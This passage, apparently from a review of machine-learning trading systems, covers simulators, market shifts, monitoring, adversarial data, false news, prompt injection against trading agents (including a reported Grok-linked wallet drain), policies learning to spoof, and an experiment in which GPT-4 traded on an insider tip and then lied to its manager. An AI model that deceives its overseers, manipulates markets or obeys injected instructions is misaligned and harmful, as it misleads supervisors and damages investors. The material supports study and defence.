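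In the paper's results table, funding contributed 71 of the 350 percentage points of total return, or about a fifth, although the abstract attributes 71% of the return to funding. Execution and fees cost 54 points. Most of the profit came from price changes during a period when Bitcoin rose strongly and the policy was usually a buyer. With 250 different random starting weights, the total return ranged from 65% to 502% and averaged about 300%, so the 350% result was somewhat lucky. The test is still stronger than most because the policy always paid the spread, but it leaves out market impact.

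Zhu and Cai contrast it with a study by Mahayana and colleagues (2022), in which a PPO policy trading Bitcoin on one-minute data failed to beat buying and holding. The studies used different periods, contracts and rewards, so they do not contradict each other. Holding Bitcoin is also an imperfect benchmark for a policy that takes less risk.

### Simulators that react

A reactive simulator, such as ABIDES, replaces the fixed prices of replay with artificial traders that send orders to a simulated order book. When the policy buys, it uses up available sell orders, and the other traders may change their behaviour. This addresses the main weakness of replay, but the results now depend on how realistic those traders are.

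*When AI Trading Agents Compete* (2025) tested a learned market maker against a program that bought or sold a large order in equal slices. The buying program's costs fell from 7.05 to 0.24 basis points (hundredths of a per cent), even though the market maker learned to profit from it. The selling program's costs fell from 10.36 to 2.31. Perhaps the market maker supplied offers that the simulated market had lacked. Chance may also have contributed, since there were only 20 test episodes for each direction, and the result is not strong evidence about real markets.

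A simulator can produce convincing prices for the wrong reasons. Ishbulatov (2026), in *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo*, cites a 1993 experiment in which artificial traders who acted at random, limited only by their budgets, achieved about the same market efficiency as experienced people. He proposes a simulator whose traders learn from data on real behaviour, but has not built it. His validation plan requires simulated returns to have as many extreme values as real ones, and calm and turbulent periods to cluster as they do in markets. Spreads, order-book depth and price impact should match real data, and the simulator should reproduce past crises. It should also do better than random traders, since otherwise the added complexity has no benefit.

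These checks are sensible, but two simulators can match the same historical prices and still react differently to a large new order. A policy will learn to exploit the reaction of the simulator it trains in. Zhu and Cai therefore recommend testing policies in several plausible simulators, then on paper and in shadow operation, and finally with a limited amount of real money. Paper trades do not move prices, so only the real orders can test the predicted impact. Small orders test it only at small sizes, so a firm that wants to trade more has to increase its orders gradually and check the actual cost at each size.

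## When the market changes after training

Even a simulator with realistic costs trains a policy on past markets, and later markets may behave differently. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. In trading, a regime is a period in which a market behaves in roughly one way, and a change of regime is a common form of distribution shift. A drop in profit does not prove that a shift has occurred, because a strategy with a lucky backtest will earn less than the backtest suggested even if the market stays the same.

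### What can change

A model learns from pairs of inputs x and later returns r. The probability of a pair is the product of two factors:

P(x, r) = P(x) × P(r | x)

P(x) describes how often different inputs occur, and P(r | x) describes the returns that follow them. Either can change without the other. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, 2026) separates the source of a shift from its visible effects, such as unusual data or lower rewards. This matters in trading because losses that look similar can have different sources and need different fixes.

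The VIX, an index of the share-price volatility that option traders expect, rose abruptly in March 2020 and closed at 82.69 on 16 March. Between 2012 and 2019 it had never closed above 41. A neural network trained on those years with the VIX as an input would still have produced a trade that day, by extending whatever pattern it had fitted to lower values.

The relation between inputs and returns changed in 2022. For about two decades, US government bonds had tended to rise when shares fell sharply. Then inflation and higher interest rates pushed both down, and over the year the S&P 500 lost 18% and the main index of US investment-grade bonds lost 13%. A policy that had learned to move into bonds after a bad week for shares would have kept doing so, because those weeks looked much the same in its inputs as before.

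Market rules can change too, and a policy often has no input that describes them. The crypto exchange Binance charged no fees on its main Bitcoin pairs from July 2022 to March 2023. Suppose a policy trained in that period learned to make trades that gained 0.05% per round trip. At the exchange's standard fee of 0.1% per order, each round trip would lose 0.15%, and the policy would keep trading just as often. Zhu and Cai also list delisted assets and missing data vendors among such changes. A ban on short selling, like the US ban on shorting financial shares in September 2008, can leave a policy holding only the purchased half of a position meant to balance purchases against short sales.

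Finally, other traders may adopt the same signal. If good news predicts a rise of 0.5% over the next day, traders who buy on the news push the price up sooner, and a slower policy gains less from the same orders. With trading costs of 0.2%, a 58% fall in the predictable rise, from 0.5% to 0.21%, cuts the net profit from 0.3% to 0.01%.

### How signals fade

McLean and Pontiff (2016) examined 97 published predictors of American share returns and found that portfolios based on them earned 26% less between the end of the original sample and publication, and 58% less after publication. They reason that overfitting can explain at most the 26% fall, since investors could not yet have read the papers. The further fall is consistent with investors learning of the patterns and trading on them, which reduces the returns.

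Zhu and Cai report that the news classifications Lopez-Lira and Tang obtained from GPT models also predicted share prices less well as use of the technology spread. They caution that the timing doesn't establish that wider use caused the decline.

The best evidence on whole funds comes from *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026), which classified a hedge fund as AI-driven only if its strategy description explicitly mentioned AI techniques for prediction and trading signals. NBER, the American economic research organisation that issued the paper, summarises the results for 7,896 American hedge funds between 2005 and 2024 in *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). Before 2017, AI-driven funds earned about 0.5 percentage points a month more than other funds, or 6 points a year. In later years the difference was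 statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Early adopters also lost their advantage, so weak latecomers can't fully explain the decline. Firm quality can't fully explain it either, because AI-driven funds beat other funds run by the same adviser by about 0.35 points a month. The decline looks like signal decay, but the gap would also have closed, even with AI just as useful as before, if the other funds had begun to use similar models without mentioning them.

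Returns were also less correlated among AI-driven funds, with an average correlation of 0.021 between two of them, compared with 0.124 between two other funds in the same strategy category. This is evidence against the idea that the advantage disappeared because AI-driven funds all made the same trades. However, the August 2025 version of the paper reported that AI funds moved together more, so the result evidently depends on choices in the analysis. In Meng and Chen's (2026) theoretical model, AI adoption makes signals stop working sooner and makes funds more alike, but their evidence that funds become more alike comes from simulated funds.

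*Generative AI and Asset Management* reports that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2 to 4 percentage points a year higher than funds that did not. This advantage may still be at an early stage, and the older funds' experience is a reason to expect it to shrink.

### Predictive features that did not help a policy

A signal may also fail because a policy learned to use it under different conditions. *When Valid Signals Fail* (Yang, 2026) tested this with a PPO agent that traded 20 large American shares and an S&P 500 fund. A language model, Qwen3, read each day's news and company filings and scored them for sentiment, importance, novelty and conflict between sources. The agent was trained on data from 2023 and 2024, then tested on the first half of 2025, when American tariffs shook the market, and on the calmer second half.

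The table compares four versions of the agent, with each version's results averaged over five random seeds. The economic data are the VIX, the ten-year Treasury yield and a measure of corporate default risk. Every version that uses more than price data also received two market-wide flags from the language model.

| Inputs | Sharpe ratio, first half | Return | Sharpe ratio, second half | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
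| Prices only | 0.01 | −5.0% | 0.81 | 11.3% |
| Prices and news | −0.41 | −16.4% | 1.00 | 13.0% |
| Prices and economic data | −0.01 | −6.2% | 1.10 | 16.0% |
| All of these | −0.27 | −13.9% | 1.04 | 15.1% |

Yang's explanation is that news about individual companies becomes noise when one shock moves the whole market. Economic data cannot rank shares, because they are the same for every company on a given day, but they can indicate when to take less risk. Both ideas are plausible, but the results support them only weakly, because no version differed significantly from the price-only agent in either half. Results also varied widely by chance between seeds. The price-only agent had a Sharpe ratio of 1.16 in the first half with one seed, but averaged 0.01 over five. Holding the S&P 500 fund in the second half gave a ratio of 1.76, better than any version of the agent.

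The features were also less predictive than the title suggests. Yang measured them by their information coefficient, the rank correlation across companies between a feature and the next five days' returns. The best feature's coefficient averaged 0.04. The paper's figure of 0.233 is that average divided by the standard deviation of the daily coefficients, and it comes from the training period, although the abstract refers to held-out data. Yang chose the prompt using data from January 2025, and in a check on February data, the prompt's sentiment signal had a slightly negative correlation with returns.

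Qwen3's memory of past events may explain part of the failure. The version used dates from July 2025, so its training text probably covered the news of 2023 and 2024 and what happened afterwards. If this made the features seem more useful during the agent's training than they were later, the agent would have learned to rely on them too much, even if the market had not changed.

The way inputs were prepared could also keep this agent from detecting a market shift. In training, the VIX averaged 16.1 with a standard deviation of 3.3, and the software capped inputs at ten standard deviations from the average. If the software kept using these training figures afterward, the policy received the same input for every VIX above about 49.

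### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The quickest warning usually comes from comparing recent inputs with the training data. If a share's daily volatility doubles from 1% to 2%, its variance quadruples. Under normal returns, a variance estimated from 20 days of data has a standard error of about 32% of the true variance, so a month of data is more than enough to show the change. But a builder who tests 300 indicators daily at the 1% level should expect three false alarms a day. Testing each indicator separately also misses unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a rising VIX together with rising share prices.

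Disagreement within an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, can reveal unfamiliar combinations of market conditions. In a familiar market, five networks might recommend investing between 38% and 42% of the account. If their recommendations instead range from −50% to 90%, the training data probably did not determine how much to invest. Agreement is less informative, because models trained on the same data can share the same mistake.

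Qin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *FineFT*, built a system that recognises unfamiliar inputs and falls back to a safer action. It trades crypto perpetual futures with fivefold leverage, and works as follows:

1. Several value-based networks train on data from 2022. Each piece of experience mainly updates the network that already predicts it best, so the networks specialise.
2. The researchers divide January to May 2023 into five market types by the slope of the price, and keep the most profitable network for each.
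3. For each type, they train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the inputs and then tries to reconstruct them. It reconstructs familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones poorly.
4. In use, the system ranks each autoencoder's recent errors against its errors on its own market type. If the best match is good enough, the network for that type trades.
5. Otherwise a fallback takes over. It opens no positions, keeps an existing one as long as that trade has lost no more than 5%, and closes it after that.

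The test ran from June to December 2023 and included twelve other methods. The table compares FineFT with whichever of them earned the most on each contract.

| Contract | FineFT return | Best rival's return | FineFT drawdown | That rival's drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB | 83.7% | 86.7% | 15.5% | 34.9% |
| Bitcoin | 76.9% | 33.4% | 23.5% | 42.6% |
| Polkadot (DOT) | 18.4% | 220.4% | 21.9% | 32.4% |
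| Ether | 39.1% | 48.7% | 17.0% | 48.3% |

FineFT was the only method that made money on all four contracts, and nobody could have known in advance which rival would do best. It earned the most only on Bitcoin, although the paper claims the highest profit on two contracts. Its low drawdowns came partly from staying out of the market. The fallback was in control most of the time, and more often as the test moved further from the training data. On Polkadot, FineFT closed just two positions in seven months. A rival with much less volatile returns had even smaller drawdowns on Polkadot (4.7%) and Ether (6.1%), but it lost money on both.

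The familiarity threshold partly explains this caution. For Bitcoin it was 0.5, which roughly means that recent inputs had to be at least as familiar as typical data from the best-matching market type. For Polkadot it was 0.76, so even ordinary data would often have fallen short. A threshold that strict can make the system use its fallback most of the time.

Still, the experiment gives a good reason for a fallback. Without one, all the autoencoders matched unfamiliar markets about equally badly, and the system switched back and forth between networks, incurring trading costs each time. The size of the benefit is uncertain because Qin and colleagues did not repeat the training with different seeds. Using three agents instead of five lowered the Bitcoin return from 77% to 53%, and using seven lowered it to 60%.

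An autoencoder that receives only inputs cannot detect a change in the outcomes that follow them. If a familiar pattern starts to predict losses instead of gains, FineFT will still select the network that trades on it. Detecting this change requires data on outcomes, which accumulate much more slowly than inputs.

### How long profit takes to reveal a change

Suppose a strategy's true annual Sharpe ratio drops from 1 to 0. A firm that looks only at profit needs about four years of returns to detect the drop at two standard errors. This is as long as it takes to tell a strategy with a ratio of 1 from luck, because the standard error after y years is again 1/√y. Even after four years, the chance that the measured average is low enough to cross the two-standard-error threshold is only 50%. Raising it to 80% takes about eight years. The calculation also assumes that the firm knows when the change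 happened and that the old ratio really was 1, though that figure may be an overestimate from a backtest.

A drop of size d in a strategy's annualized Sharpe ratio takes (2/d)² years to show in its returns. A drop from 1 to 0.5 takes 16 years, while a drop from 10 to 0 takes about ten trading days. A very fast trading firm with steady profits can therefore detect a drop from its returns in time, but a fund that trades monthly cannot.

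Change-point methods deal with the unknown date. A common one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up disappointing results and resets to zero when results are good enough:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + k − zₜ)

Here zₜ is the month's return divided by its usual standard deviation, and k is halfway between the average zₜ expected before and after the change. An annual Sharpe ratio of 1 is 0.289 a month, so if it falls to zero, k is 0.144. While the strategy works, C tends to return to zero. After it stops working, C rises by an average of 0.144 a month, and an alarm goes off when C exceeds a threshold.

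The threshold sets the trade-off between false alarms and delay. These figures come from a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed returns, with C assumed to be zero when the change happens.

| Alarm threshold | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4 years | 1.4 years |
| 5.8 | 9 years | 2.3 years |
| 9.2 | 32 years | 4.1 years |

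A firm that runs 20 sound strategies with the middle threshold will get more than two false alarms a year. That rate may be acceptable if an alarm only leads a person to investigate, but if alarms stop trading automatically, the firm will regularly shut down strategies that work.

Philips, Yashchin and Stein applied CUSUM to fund managers in 2003. According to the abstract at IBM Research, the method takes 40 months to detect that a manager is doing no better than the benchmark, whereas people often claim that judging a manager takes 40 years. The contrast is somewhat misleading because much of the speed comes from accepting more mistakes. For a good manager with an annual information ratio of 0.5, the approximation above gives a 40-month delay only if false alarms occur about every seven years.

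Checking forecasts usually reveals a change sooner than checking profits. The daily information coefficient of Yang's best feature had a mean of 0.233 times its standard deviation, so about (2/0.233)² = 74 daily readings would show a drop to zero at two standard errors. The wait would be longer because the five-day returns overlap, but still shorter than with profits. A reinforcement learning policy that produces no forecasts can't be checked this way.

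Costs are easier to monitor. A fee increase is visible on the first order, and a rise in the average gap between expected and actual prices can show up after a few dozen orders. Zhu and Cai recommend tracing changes in performance to their sources, such as market exposure, volatility, costs, execution and the model's output, because a rising market can keep total profit up even when the model's signal is failing.

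### Adapting without forgetting

The simplest way to adapt is rolling retraining, which means regularly refitting the model to the most recent data, such as the last two years. This removes old patterns from the training data, but also old crises. A two-year window ending in April 2022 no longer contains the crash of March 2020. An expanding window keeps all the data, but the 23 trading days of that crash make up less than 1% of ten years of data, and the model adjusts slowly to anything new.

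Online learning updates the model after every new observation. Suppose each new day's data get a weight of 1% and everything older keeps 99% of its previous weight. The model then learns half of a new pattern in 69 trading days and forgets half of the old one in the same time, because the daily weight controls both rates. By the tariff shock of April 2025, the crash of March 2020 would have had practically no weight left. With a daily weight of 0.1%, the crash would still have had about 28% of its original weight, but the model would take almost three years to learn half of a new pattern.

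A model that learns quickly also learns from noise. If each new day gets a weight of 1%, the estimate of a signal's average return is based on the equivalent of about 200 days of data. For a signal with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, this estimate has the wrong sign nearly a fifth of the time. The model would then abandon a working signal or trade against it, even though the market had not changed.

Neural networks can forget even faster than these weights imply, because they use the same connections for different situations. Training on a calm market changes connections that the network also used in a crash. Qin and colleagues say that experience from one type of market poisons performance in another, so they train specialised networks.

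Experience replay reduces forgetting by storing past experience and mixing it into later training. With random sampling from ten years of daily data, a batch of 64 examples contains on average only 0.6 from the 2020 crash. Prioritised replay draws surprising examples more often. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) notes that such methods solve only part of the problem and don't correct errors in the simulator. Old experience may also reflect old fees and trading rules, so a builder who replays a crisis may have to recalculate the rewards.

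Regime-conditioned policies avoid overwriting by keeping different behaviour for different conditions. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) traces models of markets that alternate between hidden states to Hamilton's 1989 work. A trading system can switch between separate policies, as FineFT does, or give one policy inputs that describe the regime, as Yang did with the economic data. But each specialised policy has less data to learn from, and none has trained on a regime that has never occurred.

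*Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (2026) points out that a classifier that reacts slowly keeps the wrong policy after the market changes, while one that reacts quickly switches policies needlessly. If each switch costs 0.2% of the portfolio, one needless switch a week costs about 10% a year.

Most language-model agents have frozen weights, so they adapt to the market through their prompts, their memories, or the influence that a larger system gives each agent. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) warns that an agent that does well early can keep too much influence after conditions change. A memory of past successes can similarly tie an agent to the market regime in which those successes happened.

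### Why every update needs a new test

An updated model is a new strategy, so its predecessor's record is only partly relevant to it. A firm that retrains every month uses twelve different policies a year, and none runs long enough for its profits to show whether it works. The firm can, however, test the retraining procedure. It fixes the length of the training window, the retraining schedule and the settings in advance, then evaluates them together by walk-forward testing. If it later changes the window because recent profits were poor, it is again choosing settings by their backtest results.

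Zhu and Cai propose treating each adaptation as a controlled experiment. The firm states beforehand what will trigger an update, runs the new version in shadow (recording its decisions without trading on them), and compares it with the current version before approving it. The firm also keeps a permanent record of which version was active, and it must be able to restore the previous version without relying on the failing model.

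Even a shadow comparison cannot quickly show that the new version is more profitable. Suppose both versions have the same volatility, their returns have a correlation of 0.9, and the new one's true Sharpe ratio is higher by 0.5. The difference in their average returns would take about 3.2 years to reach two standard errors. A few weeks in shadow are more useful for finding errors, such as excessive trading, oversized positions or new reactions to missing data.

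The firm should also test each candidate on past crises, because a model may improve on recent data while losing what it learned about crashes. The test becomes less informative with repeated use. If builders keep adjusting candidates until they do well on data from March 2020, they will end up with a model fitted to that crash. Invented crises with different causes and speeds reduce this problem, but they can only include dangers that somebody has thought of.

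## False inputs and unlawful strategies

A trading system's inputs sometimes look unusual because someone is trying to make it err. An attacker who knows roughly how such systems read prices or news can feed them data that lead to a bad trade. A trading system can also learn to mislead other traders if doing so is profitable and nothing in its training discourages it.

### Small changes to market data

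A model that tolerates large random errors in its inputs can still fail when an attacker makes tiny, deliberate changes to them. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 6,000 inputs by a weight of plus or minus 0.01, adds up the results, and forecasts a rise if the total is positive. An attacker who shifts every input by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total will lower it by 0.6. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the total by less than 0.01. Neural networks are more complicated but often respond to small changes in much the same way.

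*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) tested false inputs on models that read the order book, the list of buy and sell orders waiting at each price. The models used the average price of the waiting orders, weighted by size, to forecast whether a share would rise, fall or stay about level over the next ten seconds. Anyone can move that average by placing orders. For Ford shares, well-chosen orders lowered one network's accuracy from 37% to 7%. These orders required about $24,000 of capital on average and made up 0.4% of the shares in the book. Random orders worth more than $2 million lowered accuracy by only 3 points. Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost twenty times as much and an attacker could move the average only in coarse steps.

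This attacker knew the network's weights, the correct answer and the rest of the minute's data, which no real trader could know. In a more realistic version, Goldblum and colleagues prepared one fixed pattern of orders against a different model, using only past data. The pattern changed between 12% and 40% of the correct forecasts it targeted. This test still replayed recorded prices, so no other trader reacted to the false orders. The models were also right only 34% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the results are weak evidence about the systems that trading firms use.

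*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) considered a more powerful attacker, who controlled the data feed between broker and trader and could change the prices it carried. Changes averaging 0.02%, or two cents on a 100-dollar share, led three networks to forecast a rise in more than 92% of cases on average, although the price rose in only half of them. A change designed for one network worked almost as well on the others, perhaps because all three used the same code to prepare their data.

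Later work looked for the weakness in how models represent the order book. Many models take as input only the nearest few price levels that contain orders. *Towards Robust Representation of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models* (2021) points out that a very small order at an empty price creates a new level, which shifts the others along and pushes real information out of the input. A representation with a fixed slot for each price would change in only one place. *Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) found that misleading orders could harm some participants in a simulated order book. All of this evidence comes from simulations or recorded data.

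Nehemya and colleagues also tested defences, unrealistically assuming that the defender knew the exact change to look for. Retraining a network on data that included 40% altered examples lowered the share of forecasts that predicted a rise under attack from over 90% to about 70%. Half of the forecasts should have predicted a rise, so this removed roughly half of the attack's effect. Retraining also lowered the network's accuracy on clean data from almost 70% to just under 60%, which may cost a trader more than the attack would. One detector missed the altered data, and another raised too many false alarms.

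Comparing prices from several brokers is simpler and should expose tampering with a single feed, but it can't expose misleading orders, because those are real and appear in every feed.

### Faked trading volume

In crypto, the exchange itself may supply the false data. Wash trading is trading with oneself to create the appearance of activity, and an exchange that reports more volume attracts more customers. *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li et al., 2023) examined 29 exchanges and estimated that fake trades made up on average more than 70% of the volume reported by the unregulated ones.

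Researchers looked for patterns that are hard to fake. In many natural data sets, about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, and trade sizes on regulated exchanges followed this pattern. People also tend to trade in round sizes, such as exactly one coin, while a program that generates fake trades may not. These tests estimate how much of an exchange's volume is fake but don't identify individual fake trades, so a builder can't use them to remove those trades from the training data.

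Faked volume causes two errors in a learned trading system. If only 30% of the volume is real, the square-root rule understates market impact by a factor of 1.8, so an order with an expected impact of 0.20% has an actual impact of 0.37%. The model may also learn that a jump in volume precedes a price move when the exchange's own program produced the jump, and that pattern can vanish when the program changes. A builder can leave out suspicious exchanges or estimate impact from the system's own completed orders. The estimates by Cong, Li and colleagues are several years old, so they give a reason to check an exchange's volume but don't show how much of it is fake today.

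### False news

False news moved markets long before language models began trading. In 2000, a fake press release cost Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost about $136 billion within three minutes. A language-model agent can now read such a report and trade on it before anyone checks it.

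Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, measured how often false inputs change a trading agent's decisions. Their basic agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a share. They added one false item to its news for 15 American companies and counted an attack as successful if the action or the number of shares changed. False information changed the decision in 62% of runs, and text that tried to override the agent's instructions changed it in 14%. In 150 repeat runs without an attack, the decision never changed.

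The difference makes sense, because an agent told to trade on news is following its instructions when it acts on a false report. The agent could not check the report, and it responded more to whether the text looked like news than to what the text claimed. A filter that blocks everything written like urgent news would also block real urgent news.

Stronger models were less affected, but the false items in the five strongest attacks still changed 44% of GPT-4o's decisions and 45% of GPT-5's, compared with 65% of the small model's. GPT-4o detected fake indicators when they contradicted its market data, but a false report of an executive's arrest does not contradict those data.

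Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item labeled as adversarial, but the same items changed 46% of its decisions when they appeared as ordinary headlines. A safety test that labels its attacks can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), by the same researchers, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three sold their whole position after one fake headline and did the same after reading the Emulex press release.

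False inputs can change an agent's decisions without causing a loss. In a two-month backtest on six shares, Wang and Saxena gave agents 10,000 dollars each and let them borrow another 10,000. Repeated false good news left the agents 1,309 dollars richer on average than without it, mostly because one share rose strongly. Repeated false bad news cost them 309 dollars. The attacker controlled the agents' positions but not later prices, and would need their own money in the market to profit.

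### Hidden instructions and false records

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a language model will read as part of its task, such as a web page or a message. The 14% success rate is less reassuring than it may seem because that agent could only choose a trade. An attacker could gain much more from an agent that can also transfer money.

The clearest documented loss happened in May 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, a user of the social network X reportedly asked Grok, a chatbot, to translate an encoded message and pass the result to Bankrbot, a trading bot connected to Grok's crypto wallet. Bankrbot treated the result as an order and transferred 3 billion DRB tokens out of the wallet. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts their value at $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked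 Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that Bankr, the company behind the bot, says it has recovered 80% of the funds and that the rest is in dispute.

In February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde caused a larger loss without any attacker being involved. It misread a request for a small donation and sent a stranger its entire holding of a coin, worth $441,000, according to the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). Neither loss came from a bad trade, and an account that could trade but not transfer funds would have prevented both.

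Attackers can also give an agent false information about its own account. *TradeTrap* tested this on two agents that traded the stocks of about 100 large American companies for a month. The adaptive agent chose its own tools and steps, and the procedural agent followed a fixed sequence.

| What the researchers changed | Adaptive agent's return, before and after | Procedural agent's return, before and after |
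|---|---|---|
| Its instructions | 7.8%, 0.9% | 0.9%, 0.6% |
| Its stored trading history | 7.8%, 1.9% | 1.0%, −0.2% |
| Its reported holdings | 7.8%, 9.8% | 0.9%, −61.0% |

The false holdings were the most dangerous change, even though the adaptive agent earned more with them. It kept reading that it didn't own a certain share, so it kept buying more, and the share's price happened to rise. The procedural agent kept reading that it still owned a share it had already sold, so it went on selling until it had a huge short position in a rising market.

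*TradeTrap* also found that false news lowered the adaptive agent's return from 11.6% to 5.3%. It concludes that the procedural agent resisted false news better, but gives no result for that agent with genuine news, so the comparison is weak. One month is also too short to measure the damage reliably. The researchers left the true record of trades intact, so a program that checked the agent's holdings against it before each order would have caught the false holdings immediately.

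### Defences for language-model agents

Adding agents helps only if one of them checks the others' work. Wang and Saxena compared four arrangements of agents on eight shares, with five types of false information.

| Arrangement | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk reviewer, then trader | 28% |
| Three analysts, then an agent that combines their views, then trader | 9% |
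| Three analysts who debate, then trader | 74% |

The combining agent compared the false claim with the other evidence and passed a cautious summary to the trader, which usually did not act on the claim. In the debate, the analysts persuaded one another, so the trader saw what looked like agreement.

The 9% result is promising, but a trader that ignores a false report of an arrest may also ignore a true one. This is the most important possible drawback, and the researchers did not test for it. They found that the arrangement was no more passive than a single agent on ordinary days, but that check covered only eight decisions, one of which was a trade.

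Instructing agents to trade cautiously also helped. In a separate test on five shares, false news changed 70% of an aggressive agent's decisions and 28% of a cautious one's. Adding ordinary headlines did not help, as the strongest false reports still worked when mixed with 240 others.

Wang and Saxena also propose requiring confirmation from independent sources and limiting how far one unconfirmed report can change a position. The limit is probably more practical, because news can lose its trading value while the system waits for confirmation. No one has yet measured the effect of either safeguard. None of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed both checked where a news item came from and compared it with other sources before trading.

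### How profit can teach a policy to spoof

Spoofing, the use of orders one intends to cancel, can raise a policy's reward. Suppose a policy wants to sell 1,000 shares at 10.00 dollars and displays a large order to buy at a slightly lower price. Other traders take this as a sign of demand and raise their bids by 3 cents. The policy sells at 10.03 and cancels its purchase. Its extra reward is, on average,

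extra reward = shares sold × price change − chance that the false order fills × loss if it does

If the false order has a 2% chance of filling and would then lose 500 dollars, the expected loss is 10 dollars and the expected extra reward is 30 − 10 = 20 dollars. A reward based only on portfolio value does not penalise the deception, so training makes it more likely.

The result depends on other traders reacting to the order. Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated a market with some traders who ignored the order book and others who used it to predict prices. The second group made prices more accurate but also made spoofing effective. In a simulator that replays recorded prices, the price change in the formula is zero, so a policy can't learn to profit from spoofing. It can learn to do so in a simulator where prices react to orders, which is otherwise more realistic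 for training.

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, a policy trained only for profit in a reactive simulated market discovered spoofing by itself, and spoofing was the most profitable strategy available. A separate model, trained on examples to recognise spoofing, was then used to adjust the policy's rewards and actions. The policy stopped spoofing and still made money, although less than before.

This is good evidence that a profit reward can produce spoofing and that training can discourage it. But the recogniser was trained on a hand-programmed spoofer, so it may miss new forms of manipulation. If a policy earns more whenever the recogniser fails, training also rewards it for finding such forms.

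Other results are less direct. The optimiser in Goldblum and colleagues' study produced order patterns that resembled known spoofing, but its objective was already to mislead a model. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained a manipulator on crypto data and found that it had the fewest but longest periods of stress. The agent's reward function defined it as a manipulator, so the study doesn't show that ordinary profit-seeking leads to manipulation. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research in which informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise.

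In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, suggested that a trading policy might learn that it earns the most in unstable markets and therefore make a shock worse when one arrives. Its behaviour on normal days might give no sign of this. Hall presented this as a thought experiment and said he had not seen it in markets. In November 2026, Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* reported a similar warning from Hall, which also covered collusion.

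### Insider trading by a language model

A language model can also break a trading rule that it has read and understood. In 2023, the safety organisation Apollo Research tested GPT-4 as a trading agent at a simulated firm. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn describe the experiment in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*.

The model had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It received messages that the firm was doing badly and needed better results, and it failed to find good trades. A colleague then told it about a merger that was not yet public. The model could reason in private before acting, and afterwards it had to explain the trade to its manager.

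GPT-4 traded on the tip in about 75% of runs. In about 90% of those runs, it then gave the manager a false reason, such as market trends, although it mentioned the tip in its private reasoning. It traded on the tip less often when the researchers reduced the pressure or discouraged illegal conduct more strongly.

The experiment showed that a model could do this without anyone asking it to. The rates are a poor guide to how often it would happen at a real firm, because the researchers tested only one situation, which they designed to make the illegal trade tempting. The false explanations matter more for oversight, since a supervisor who read only the agent's stated reasons would have missed most of the illegal trades.

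Tests of newer models have mostly covered related behaviour. *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024) asked several models to act as the head of a financial firm that could misuse customers' money to pay its debts. The models differed widely in how often they misused the money, and they responded to expected profit and regulation much as economic theory predicts. Newer or more capable models therefore cannot be assumed to obey financial rules.

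Training can reduce such behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a written rule against covert actions, which reduced these actions from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. Part of the improvement came from the model detecting that it was being tested, so the rate in real use could be higher. The tests were not specifically about trading, and o3 has since had several successors.

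### The problem of intent

American law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. The definition requires intent because honest traders also cancel orders. Two traders could send identical orders and cancellations with only one of them breaking the law.

With conventional software, prosecutors can look for intent in the instructions. An American jury convicted Michael Coscia of spoofing in 2015 after the programmer he had hired to build his trading program testified that Coscia wanted large orders to act as decoys. A learned policy might send the same orders even if its builder asked only for profit. Its weights make some actions more likely than others, but they contain no statement of purpose, and perhaps nobody knew what the policy would do.

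In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, the lawyer Joseph A. Hall asks whether anything can replace scienter, the guilty state of mind that securities fraud requires, if no person is behind the crime. His example is a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out without human instruction.

Regulators can partly avoid the question of intent by judging conduct by its effects. European Union rules can treat an order as manipulation if it is likely to give a misleading signal, whatever the trader intended. But large honest orders also change what others believe about supply and demand, so supervisors still have to ask whether an order had a legitimate reason, which is partly a question about intent.

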